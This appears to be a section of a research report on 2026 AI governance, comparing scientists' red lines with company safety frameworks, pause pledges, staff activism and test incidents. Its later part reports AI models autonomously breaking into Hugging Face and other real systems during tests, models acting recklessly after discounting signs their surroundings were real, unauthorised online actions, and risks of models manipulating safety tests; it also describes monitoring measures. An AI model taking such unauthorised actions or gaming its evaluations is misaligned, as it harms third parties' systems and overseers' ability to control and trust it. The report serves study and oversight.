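The few remaining signers worked at smaller developers such as Thinking Machines and at Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral. The total kept rising. Le360's *More than 1,200 AI workers urge US government to “deliberately pace” development* (2026) puts it at 1,273 by 30 July, and Willison gives a later figure of 1,324.

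No Chinese company appears among the employers on the 28 July list, and Le360 names none two days later. Because the appeal was addressed to Washington, researchers in Beijing had little reason to sign it and perhaps good reason not to. But the concern exists in China too. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that Tang Jie of Zhipu has said recursive self-improvement will require international cooperation.

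Anthropic, OpenAI and Google together had 1,054 staff on the July list, compared with 47 on the Global Call. Sam Bowman, who signed two IDAIS statements, is also on the July list. The July signers addressed a subject close to that of the first Beijing red line, self-improvement, but they did not name anything that a model must never be able to do.

The statement addresses the government mainly because, according to its text, each company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. A company that stopped would lose customers and researchers to rivals, which would still build the models it was worried about. In *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026), outside experts say that the companies want a neutral party that can verify a slowdown and hold everyone to the same rules. Rivals that agree among themselves to hold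 back products may also break competition law, a problem that Stephanie Chan, a research scientist at Google, raised in her comment on the statement.

People with very different views could also sign the request. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic wrote that he did not think the current pace was dangerous yet. Danny Sawyer of Google thought pacing could do more harm than good if done carelessly, but signed because he preferred a planned attempt to an improvised one. Micah Carroll of OpenAI thought an internationally coordinated slowdown, or even an indefinite ban on AI development, might soon be urgent. The first two would not have signed a demand that employers stop training, and most of the executives probably wouldn't have either.

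Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, criticised this breadth because "emerging risks" could mean either today's security incidents or the end of humanity, and readers would take the milder meaning. Mowshowitz agreed that the ambiguity was deliberate but defended it as necessary to get so many signatures. Both are probably right. The wording made the list long, but it also means that readers can't tell from the list how many signers would support stopping any particular model.

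John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wanted the companies to start designing pacing mechanisms voluntarily, before the government got involved. In September, the lead sponsors of three state AI safety laws went further. In a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), they called on the companies to set up a mutually agreed pacing framework immediately. Staff had also asked Washington for help, but Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that month, "We can't pause," because China would not, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

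### What staff can do besides sign

Staff influence decisions mainly through advice. Before OpenAI dismissed him in October 2026, the safety researcher Tomek Korbak had worked on why the reasoning of its newest models had become harder to monitor. Such findings can delay a launch if executives accept them. But executives can decide that the evidence is too thin or that another safeguard makes up for the weakness, and outsiders will rarely learn that anyone objected.

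Refusing to work is more forceful, but many employees have to take part. In 2018, thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, a contract to analyse drone footage for the US military. About a dozen resigned, and Google let the contract lapse and promised not to build AI for weapons, but it dropped that promise in 2025. In November 2023, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave after the board dismissed chief executive Sam Altman, and the board took him back within days. The staff had enough power to overrule the board, which had the most formal power over the company, but they used it to protect the chief executive. The 3% of OpenAI's staff who signed the July statement had not threatened to do anything.

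No similar refusal to train or release a frontier model is publicly known. Refusal may also be becoming less effective, because a company can replace an objecting engineer more easily if a model does most of that engineer's coding. Anthropic disclosed in June 2026 that Claude wrote more than 80% of its internal code, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

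Resigning attracts attention but means giving up influence inside the company. Jacob Coxon, who had signed the July statement, left Anthropic in early September and accused both it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". He had been there four months and left two months before his shares would have vested, he told Axios (*Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, 2026). His post had more than 115 million views within days. Someone who leaves can no longer argue in meetings or see test results, and their successor may be less worried.

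Recruits can have a subtler influence on the companies they turn down, according to *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). Amodei recalls asking new recruits to tell those companies which responsible practice had drawn them to Anthropic, and writes that the companies almost always became more interested in the practice. This account comes from an employer who benefits from it, and the method works only if candidates consider one company more responsible than the rest. Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, thought neither was more responsible than the rest.

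Some staff dissent publicly and stay. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, backed Coxon and put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%. He added that the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* that Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic safety team, also backed Coxon. The reports of their comments don't mention any punishment. But a company can tolerate general opinions more easily than the disclosure of details about a particular model, and outsiders would need those details to challenge a release.

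The boundary became less clear in October, when OpenAI dismissed Korbak and his colleagues Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, all signers of the July statement. OpenAI accused them of mishandling sensitive information. It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct (*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026). OpenAI did not connect the dismissals to the Hugging Face investigation or to METR, the outside evaluation group involved in it. Korbak, the technical contact for METR, said OpenAI told him orally that it was dismissing him over how he had communicated with the group. Wang said the company cited her access to an executive's email, which she had been given for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove.

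In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni denied leaking to the press and wrote that their former colleagues were now afraid to speak up. The public evidence doesn't settle who is right, and nobody involved has said the signatures were the reason for the dismissals. But a dismissal can discourage others even if the company had good grounds for it, particularly when staff don't know what they were.

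Whistleblowing, in the strict sense, means reporting wrongdoing to someone who can act on it. Axios called Coxon a whistleblower, but he said that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors. He worried about what the race would lead to. Many concerns about red lines are also about future consequences, and there may be no breach to report, because a company can build a dangerous model without breaking a law or its own policy. Legal protection for whistleblowers, where it exists, protects only against retaliation.

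### Did staff pressure change decisions in 2026?

By November the disagreement inside the companies had sharpened. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), which draws on more than two dozen sources, reports that many employees no longer believed their companies could safely release the strongest internal models. Some wanted to keep such models for internal use, while others wanted to stop training new ones. Several said executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were.

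OpenAI answered that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might slow down or hold back even to its own disadvantage. Its point about internal models is a good objection to the milder of the staff's two proposals, because the Beijing red line on self-improvement also covers internal use.

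The best evidence that staff influenced a decision is Nolan's September report that OpenAI and Anthropic had taken steps to pause training "partly in response" to the July statement. For OpenAI, the timing makes this doubtful. Altman said the Hugging Face breach had forced the company to pause training, and Mowshowitz was citing that remark the day after the statement appeared. Staff may have pressed the company privately before then, since the statement had circulated among them before publication, but Altman did not mention any such pressure. The pause did not last long. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in early September and told reporters that it had begun training a significantly more powerful model on 28 August, a month after hundreds of its employees had signed.

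In September Altman told an all-hands meeting that OpenAI might slow down and seek a voluntary pause with its rivals. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) links this shift to resignations, warnings from former researchers and security incidents. Staff may have helped cause the shift, but if a pause depends on competitors agreeing, each company can continue until they do.

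There is better evidence that the July statement expressed what company leaders already wanted. Anthropic had called for a globally coordinated pause mechanism on 4 June, almost eight weeks earlier, and Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape the statement's wording. Both companies endorsed it, and Amodei signed it himself. Endorsing it did not require them to give up anything unless their competitors did the same. Marks also wrote that more senior employees at AI developers tend to be more concerned, which doesn't fit the idea of worried staff pushing against complacent executives.

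Amodei's explanation for delaying Anthropic's next training run in November is also evidence, though only weak evidence, that there was no staff pressure. In the passage that StanislavKrym (2026) quotes in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, he presents the delay as a proactive step to meet a higher standard of security and alignment, and he doesn't mention staff pressure. The evidence is weak because an executive has reasons to leave such pressure out.

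Disagreement between staff and their leaders is a harder test of staff influence. Lovely (2026) reported in *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* that OpenAI employees made the company's president, Greg Brockman, back down in 2026, but that dispute seems to have been about the company's role in policy and politics rather than a model. Neither company has met the most far-reaching demand that Mills reported, to stop training new models altogether. Amodei still considers a general halt infeasible and undesirable, though he writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely.

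## What companies promised at Seoul and how it compares with the red lines

At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to set risk limits for their models and not to develop or deploy any model they could not keep within them. This is the closest that most frontier developers have come to accepting a red line. But each company chooses its own limits, and the agreement has no penalties. Anthropic has since withdrawn its own promise that it would pause regardless of what competitors did, and reviewers accuse three other developers of similar retreats.

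### What the Seoul text asks a company to do

The British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on 21 May 2024, two months after the Beijing meeting. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the text. Its first four paragraphs describe how a company should reach a decision about a model:

1. The company assesses the model's risks before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training. It considers what the model can do, where people will use it and how well the safeguards work.
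2. It sets thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable "unless adequately mitigated", and monitors how close the model is to them. It should explain how it chose the thresholds and give examples of intolerable situations.
3. It says how it will keep risks below the thresholds, for example by changing the model's behaviour or protecting the weights from theft.
4. It sets out what it will do if a model reaches a threshold. It may continue only if it judges that the remaining risk would stay below the threshold. "In the extreme", if no safeguard can achieve this, it commits "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

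In the other four paragraphs, companies promise to keep improving their methods, make someone responsible for meeting the commitments, tell the public how they are carrying them out, and explain what part outsiders play. They can withhold some details to protect security or commercial secrets. Each company also promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025.

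The company makes the judgement at every step. It should take "input from trusted actors", including its home government where appropriate, but it doesn't need anyone's approval. The commitments also say that its thresholds should align with relevant international agreements its home government has joined, which could eventually tie them to public red lines. If governments negotiated the agreement that the Global Call asks for, Seoul signatories whose home governments joined it would already have promised to align their thresholds with it.

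The UK government's announcement, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), quotes two of the four IDAIS conveners praising the commitments. Yoshua Bengio welcomed the promise to halt dangerous models but said that it would "obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures". Ya-Qin Zhang called the text a significant step for transparency. Beth Barnes, who founded the evaluation group METR, was pleased that companies had agreed to set out "red lines", although the commitments don't use the phrase.

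### Who signed, and what happens if a company breaks its word

The original sixteen signatories came from six countries:

- United States: Amazon, Anthropic, Google (including Google DeepMind, which is based in Britain), IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI
- South Korea: Naver and Samsung Electronics
- United Arab Emirates: G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute
- Canada: Cohere
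- France: Mistral AI
- China: Zhipu

The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records that more organisations joined on 7 February 2025. MLex (2025) names them as the chip designer Nvidia, the American start-up Magic, and the Chinese developers MiniMax and 01.AI. They brought the number of signatories to twenty, which does not include DeepSeek or Alibaba.

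The text sets no penalty for a company that breaks its word and creates no body to investigate complaints. Such a company mainly risks embarrassment, and only if outsiders find out. When journalists asked the British technology ministry when it would push for mandatory commitments, it replied that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves", according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024). There was already some reason to doubt that companies would keep voluntary promises. Four major developers had agreed at the previous summit, six months earlier, to let governments test models before release. Computer Weekly cites an April 2024 Politico report that three of them had not yet given Britain's AI Safety Institute the promised access.

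A company can also change its promises without formally breaking them. The signatories wrote that their approaches, "as detailed in paragraphs I-VIII", might evolve, provided they explained the changes publicly. The promise not to develop or deploy is in paragraph IV, so a company could argue that it may revise that promise too. However, the clause gives the evolving state of the science as the reason for this flexibility and doesn't mention competition.

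### The red lines beside the companies' thresholds

The Beijing red lines depend on what a model can do, while the Seoul thresholds depend on how much risk remains after safeguards. A model that could carry out a damaging cyberattack on its own crosses the Beijing line regardless of its safeguards. Under the Seoul text, the company can release that model if it considers the remaining risk tolerable after adding filters, monitoring users and restricting access.

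The difference is smaller for open-weight models. Anyone who downloads one can remove many of its safeguards, so the developer has to count most of the model's abilities as risk. A company that applied the Seoul test strictly to an open-weight release would often reach the same conclusion as the Beijing scientists.

The table compares each red line with the nearest thresholds in the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Anthropic's thresholds come from version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, and from a separate compliance framework it wrote to meet legal requirements. OpenAI's come from version 2 of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), and Google DeepMind's from version 3.1 of its Frontier Safety Framework, dated April 2026. The details of Google DeepMind's framework and Anthropic's compliance framework come from the Future of Life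 Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026).

OpenAI and Google DeepMind both use two types of capability levels. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes a "High" capability as one that could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and a "Critical" capability as one that could open unprecedented new routes. Google DeepMind has "critical" levels for severe harm and "tracked" levels for significant but less severe harm.

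| Beijing red line | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | How they compare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying or improving itself without human approval and help | AI that can replace its researchers or double the pace of AI progress | High and Critical levels for self-improvement; self-replication still under study | Critical levels for speeding up and for automating AI research | Self-improvement brings safeguards; no threshold for self-replication |
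| Seeking undue power | No direct threshold; the nearest concerns sabotage | None | None | Nothing corresponds directly |
| Helping people design weapons of mass destruction | Two levels for chemical and biological weapons | High and Critical levels for biological and chemical weapons; nuclear and radiological weapons still under study | One critical and one tracked level, including nuclear weapons | Closest match, if the safeguards work |
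| Carrying out serious cyberattacks alone | Not in the main policy; two levels in the compliance framework | High and Critical levels | One critical level for helping attackers | Same danger, but companies mostly require safeguards where the scientists want a ban |
| Consistently misleading its makers or regulators | Part of the sabotage threshold | Hiding abilities and undermining safeguards still under study | One tracked level for stealth and awareness of its situation | Partial match, with weaker consequences |

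The companies' promises match the red lines most closely on weapons because the Beijing line is about what people can do with a system. A model could contain instructions for making a weapon without increasing anyone's ability to design one, if its filter never failed. Anthropic's first threshold concerns models that could significantly help people with basic scientific training, such as an undergraduate degree, to make and use chemical or biological weapons. In response, the company uses classifiers to block dangerous exchanges, rewards people who find ways around them and protects the model weights from theft.

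The second threshold is for models that could replace one of the few hundred world-leading specialists a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon capable of at least as much damage as COVID-19. For these models, Anthropic recommends that the whole industry have protections that even well-resourced attackers would be unlikely to defeat to misuse or steal the model. That would probably take security close to level 4 on the five-level scale of the RAND research institute, which Anthropic doesn't promise to reach on its own. In its own plan, it promises only protections at least as strong as those for the first threshold, applied to more uses.

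The scale of harm also differs for cyberattacks. The Beijing signers wanted to rule out attacks causing "serious" financial losses. OpenAI counts harm as severe only if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. By that measure, a $10 billion attack would not be severe, though most people would call the losses serious. Anthropic's compliance framework starts much lower, with risks of more than fifty deaths in one incident or $1 billion in damage. These figures resemble those in California's AI law, which suggests that the law influenced them more than the scientists did.

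OpenAI's Critical level is the closest to a ban. The Future of Life Institute lists "development halts" among the responses to it, whereas the High level requires only safeguards and security. A critic argues in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that the company has not yet worked out how it will respond to Critical capabilities. If it ever specifies safeguards it considers sufficient, development could resume with the capability still in the model. The rule became a practical concern in August 2026, when OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in its coming Astra model (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026).

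The companies' self-improvement thresholds cover a case that the red line misses, in which a developer automates nearly all its research but staff still approve and take some part. Anthropic's threshold depends on how much the AI contributes, regardless of human approval. Anthropic considers it met if models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed and automation is plausibly a substantial cause.

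The measures Anthropic and Google DeepMind set out for AI self-improvement could make it safer and easier to notice, but none of them requires a company to stop it, as a ban would. Anthropic promises to log and analyse all its critical development work, test its models for bad behaviour, pursue ambitious security projects and publish reports that an outside expert reviews. Google DeepMind recommends stronger protection against theft, at level 3 on the RAND scale for AI that accelerates research and level 4 for AI that automates it.

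The companies give deception less attention than the Shanghai signers would want, since the signers believed some systems already undermine their creators' control. Google DeepMind places stealth in its lower category, so a model that reaches that level needs safeguards and an internal review but not a full safety case. Anthropic's sabotage threshold covers AI with some capacity for subterfuge that could manipulate the evidence its makers use to judge its safety. Anthropic plans to describe the risk in its reports but does not guarantee that it can keep showing the risk is low, because models may become better at detecting and manipulating tests. Any rule that relies on testing has this weakness, including the Beijing red line on deception.

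None of the three frameworks has a threshold for power seeking as such. Meta's comes nearest, because in it Meta promises to publish a description of how its models should behave, which will include avoiding "coercive power-seeking". But this sets an aim for the models' behaviour without specifying what level of power seeking would make Meta withhold a model.

None of these frameworks appears to cite a scientists' red-line statement. Anthropic justifies its thresholds with its own threat analysis and refers to RAND for security. According to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI consults academics, independent experts, the Frontier Model Forum and the US government when it chooses which risks to track. Google DeepMind draws on its own expertise and external research, and Meta holds workshops with specialists. Signatories of the red lines could be among these experts, and their ideas may have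 reached the companies that way. But biological weapons and cyberattacks were obvious subjects for any such list, and Anthropic published the first version of its policy in September 2023, before IDAIS first met.

### How the promises to pause changed

A pause pledge matters most when a company is near a threshold and a competitor is about to overtake it. Anthropic made the clearest such pledge. According to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, Anthropic's first policy said it would have to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if capabilities grew faster than it could put the necessary safety measures in place. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still summarised the policy as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that kept the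 risk acceptable.

Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, ended the unconditional promise. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, call it the most significant update to the policy so far. Anthropic now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and writes in the current version that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". In an appendix, it makes commitments that depend on competitors. It aims to follow the recommendations when it can be confident that the other relevant developers are following them too.

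According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic may also justify going ahead with a particular model partly by comparing its abilities and safeguards with those of rivals' models. If this comparison plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve. The 2024 version didn't require approval from either, so the new policy gives them more control in these cases, even as it relaxes the standard they apply. Anthropic also kept that version's roughly annual outside review, which checks whether the company follows its own procedures but not whether its decisions are safe.

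Anthropic's reason is that the danger to the world depends on all developers together. If one paused while others continued with weak safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company could no longer do safety research on the strongest models. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* repeats an executive's remark to TIME that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

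The argument has some merit, because a pause by one company wouldn't remove the danger if another released a similar model a month later. But Anthropic admits that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen". It gave up the promise before competition had forced it to choose, and a pause pledge binds a company only if it holds under that pressure. The new policy is more honest if Anthropic would have broken the old one anyway, but it is harder for outsiders to check. Besides asking whether the safeguards are ready, they now have to judge whether the benefits justify the risks and what competitors are doing.

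Some critics felt misled. The discussion in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* includes an admission that it had been easy to think Anthropic had made a binding promise to pause unilaterally, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression. One participant replied that Anthropic employees had explicitly called the policy binding more than a dozen times. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz concluded that the company was "basically giving up on hard commitments". He also credited the earlier versions with getting OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write their own frameworks, and noted that two US state laws later adopted the idea.

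OpenAI had introduced a condition tied to competitors ten months earlier, in the April 2025 version of its framework. The company may adjust its safeguards in light of risks from models that others have released. To do so, it must publicly acknowledge the change, show that the overall risk of severe harm does not increase, and keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's. These requirements do restrict the company, but the second becomes easier to meet as competitors become more reckless, because another dangerous model adds less risk when one is already available. OpenAI (2026) kept this version as the basis of its approach when it published a separate framework for its legal duties in May.

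The changes at Google DeepMind and Meta are less clear-cut. Google DeepMind's version 3.1 allows outside release once "the appropriate governance function" finds the remaining risk acceptable. In April 2026, Meta replaced its Frontier AI Framework with the Advanced AI Scaling Framework, which still has a Critical level for models whose continued development could contribute substantially to a catastrophe. When deciding on release, the chief AI officer or the director of alignment and risk can ask for more tests, require more safeguards or approve the model. Either of them could withhold a model indefinitely by continuing to ask for more, but that would be at their discretion rather than because Meta had promised to stop.

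xAI leaves room to proceed too. Its risk policy of August 2025 says that the expected benefits of a release may outweigh the risks that a particular benchmark identifies. A threshold that the company can set against expected benefits in this way is only one consideration among several.

### Promises to slow down if others do

The companies became more willing to discuss a collective pause even as they weakened or qualified their own pledges. Within days of each other in 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that they supported having the option to slow or pause frontier development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, said he would support a pause too. None of the companies offered to pause first, and the Future of Life Institute points out that they attached many conditions to their support. Several well-funded companies in several countries, including the United States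 and China, would have to stop at the same time, on identical terms that outsiders could verify.

The proposals also left out what would trigger a pause, what would end it and who would decide. The endorsements may still be sincere, since a developer that fears losing its lead has good reason to want a rule that applies to everyone. The statements also make it harder for these companies to oppose such a rule later.

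The scientists and the companies are closer here than their thresholds suggest. The Beijing signers also wanted common rules and international verification, and they didn't expect individual companies to observe the red lines on their own. But the red lines make no exception for a developer whose competitors have crossed them, so in the scientists' view, a second company whose model can carry out serious cyberattacks without human help has also crossed the line.

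### The Future of Life Institute's index

In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute published the fourth edition of its index, which grades nine developers on 37 indicators in six areas. Its staff collected public documents up to 3 June and sent each company a questionnaire, which Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered. Seven outside experts then graded the areas they knew best on the US A-to-F scale and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The Institute averaged their grades for each area, then averaged the areas. It can't check most of what companies say about themselves, and it keeps the individual reviewers' grades confidential.

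The last column adds what became of each company's Seoul promise to publish a safety framework.

| Company | Overall grade | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Seoul commitments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | B- | D+ | Signed; framework published |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | D+ | Signed; framework published |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C | D | Signed; framework published |
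| Meta | D+ (1.32) | C- | F | Signed; framework published |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | D- | F | Signed; no framework |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | D- | F | Not signed |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D | F | Signed; framework published |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | F | Not signed |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | Signed; no framework |

Anthropic got the best grade for its framework, despite the change to its pause pledge, because the reviewers found its policy the most detailed. A company can thus score well for describing risks carefully while promising less about what it will do. The reviewers also complained that most thresholds are not numerical and that few frameworks give anyone independent the power to stop a model.

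The index's most important finding for the red lines is that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have "weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally" as they approach dangerous thresholds. Axios, in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), took this as a sign that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had a durable replacement. Anthropic's own policy confirms the change, but for the other three companies the report relies on one reviewer's comments. The reviewer wrote that OpenAI had allowed for adjustments based on competitors' behaviour, that Google DeepMind had in effect voided its earlier pause commitments and that Meta had also slid back. OpenAI's framework does contain a clause allowing such adjustments, but it concerns how strong the safeguards must be, and the framework still includes a halt at the Critical level.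 It is therefore fair to call OpenAI's policy "weakened" but not "voided".

Several people behind the index are not neutral about red lines. Stuart Russell, one of the reviewers, is an IDAIS convener. Yi Zeng, another reviewer, and Max Tegmark, the Institute's president, both signed the Oxford statement. The Institute also organised the Superintelligence Statement and uses endorsement of it as an indicator, so it marks companies partly on whether they support its own campaign. One indicator out of 37 probably has little effect on the overall grades. These connections are a better reason for caution about the reviewers' broader judgements than about changes that anyone can check in the companies' documents.

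According to the Future of Life Institute, Russell said that companies were now planning to release new systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". Anthropic's policy doesn't include such a plan, but it no longer requires the company's own models to stay below a fixed level of risk whatever others do. It could therefore allow a release that the old policy would have forbidden.

METR offers a narrower but more independent check by counting which signatories published the framework they promised at Seoul. In March 2025, a month after the deadline, METR's *Common Elements* (2025) listed twelve companies with published policies. Nine months later, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) listed the same twelve of the twenty signatories: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and Nvidia.

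Thus 60% of the signatories kept the promise that is easiest to check, and that share did not rise after the first rush. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six signatories that had published no such policy. Three were Chinese, and the others were Inflection AI, Mistral and the Technology Innovation Institute. Samsung and IBM, which had summarised its existing AI governance, were also missing from the list of twelve. The strongest American developers all kept this promise, so most of the companies that did not were further from the frontier.

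METR's count doesn't measure whether companies follow what they published. The Future of Life Institute describes the frameworks of Anthropic and Meta as substantially implemented, and those of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI as still in progress. The description of Anthropic's framework is the company's own answer to the questionnaire. In paragraph IV of the Seoul text, companies promised not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they could not contain. An outsider would need internal test results and records of decisions to check whether a company kept that promise, and the text gives no outsider a right to see them.

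## What American companies did as their models neared the red lines

In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI withheld models, paused parts of their training and delayed new runs. They also released models with abilities close to those the Beijing signers said no AI system should have. The table lists the main decisions and the reasons the companies gave. "None known" in the last column means no public reference to a scientists' red-line statement was found.

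| When | Decision | Reason given | Scientists' statement cited |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Anthropic offers Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations | A leap in hacking ability | None known |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 for general use | Safeguards send some requests to a weaker model | None known |
| July and August | OpenAI pauses some training for two weeks and keeps its largest planned run on hold | The Hugging Face incident; a coming model with possibly Critical cyber capability | None |
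| July and August | Anthropic pauses some cyber tests and training environments | Time to add monitoring and secure the environments | None known, though it cites the staff letter on pacing |
| Early September | OpenAI releases GPT-6 Astra | By implication, safeguards that meet its own framework | None known |
| 20 September to 1 October | OpenAI pauses training and evaluation of its most capable models | A research model had gained limited internet access | None known |
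| November to January | Anthropic delays its next pretraining run by at least six weeks | A higher standard of security and alignment | None known |

### Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Fable 5

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April but withheld it from general sale, citing what it called a leap in hacking ability. It let selected organisations use the model to secure their own software through a programme called Project Glasswing. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, but an unclear practical gain in finding them. So the danger was at least partly real, and the restriction was not just marketing.

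Anthropic had probably settled on the restriction before the IDAIS statement from London existed, since a programme with outside partners takes time to prepare. The statement, issued that same month, called for similar measures: early access for vetted defenders and a delay before wider release. The scientists may even have had Anthropic's example in mind. Anthropic's main safety policy doesn't explain the restriction well either, since its July version has no threshold for cyberattacks. A simpler explanation is that the model could do a lot of damage and Anthropic would have been blamed for it.

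On 9 June, about two months after the first restricted release, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use (*Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). Its safeguards passed some requests to a weaker model.

The London text would allow that if the delay was long enough to assess the risk and fix weaknesses. The Beijing text is stricter, because a filter that diverts dangerous requests leaves the ability in the model. It is uncertain whether Fable 5 had quite that ability, but Anthropic based its decision on how well it could control the model's use. Anthropic hosts the model on its own servers, so it could also tighten the filters later.

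### Models that entered real systems during tests

In the July incident, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face and four other services that the company did not name, according to Fortune (2026). ABC News fairly described the attack as autonomous in *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026), since no person had directed the models at these targets. Yang reports in *OpenAI持续暂停前沿模型训练* that OpenAI's staff took about a week to notice. Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, admitted that the company had tools to detect what a model was trying to do, but had not used them in this evaluation because it underestimated the system.

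Anthropic disclosed three incidents of its own in July and a fourth by 9 September. It had deliberately switched off the models' usual cyber safeguards for the tests and told the models they were in a simulation, but the test set-up gave them access to the real internet. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic judged that the models had behaved badly by Anthropic's standards. It concluded that they had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly, but found no attempt to hide what they had done.

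The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported that Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions online during a separate test in which the institute had intentionally given it internet access. Meta and Google also confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests, according to CNN in August and *The Indian Express* in September. A misconfiguration at one company can't explain all of these incidents.

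The changes at OpenAI and Anthropic are the best documented. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, describes how the company first stopped running its frontier models in research clusters where they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. OpenAI then reviewed each type of work before letting it resume.

OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the newest models it meant to deploy. In this stage of training, a model attempts tasks and the developer's software rewards success. Containment is important because the models often work with real tools. OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold for longer while it gathered evidence from smaller ones.

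Before July, OpenAI had not monitored all training runs in which models used tools. It now requires monitoring for all such training and testing of models above a certain capability. Detectors check the model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text and pass suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the work. The monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the monitored models.

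Anthropic at first took a different public position. In a 186-page report on 14 August, it argued that a developer that followed the safeguards it described would not need to pause its most capable models, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Two and a half weeks later, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused some work after its July incidents.

Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that Anthropic stopped external cyber evaluations of unreleased models and briefly stopped its own. It also suspended the riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks. By 1 September most of this training had resumed, but some environments remained suspended pending a manual review or better monitoring.

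Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and each team had to meet set security criteria before returning to its old job. Product teams stopped developing new features in the meantime. The pause is somewhat credible because a company seeking only good publicity would have had little reason to take engineers off its products.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded an AI standards non-profit, told Fortune (2026) that the changes were "a good first step". He wanted pacing that outsiders could predict and verify, and thought serious preventive controls still seemed to be missing.

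### OpenAI's first Critical model

On 7 August, OpenAI determined that its coming Astra models might have Critical cyber capabilities, the highest level in its safety framework. At this level, OpenAI requires safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk during development, even for models it does not plan to release. The August pause therefore followed partly from a rule the company already had. Sam Altman said no single event had led to the pause, and Pachocki said some of the new protections went further than the framework required, according to Yang.

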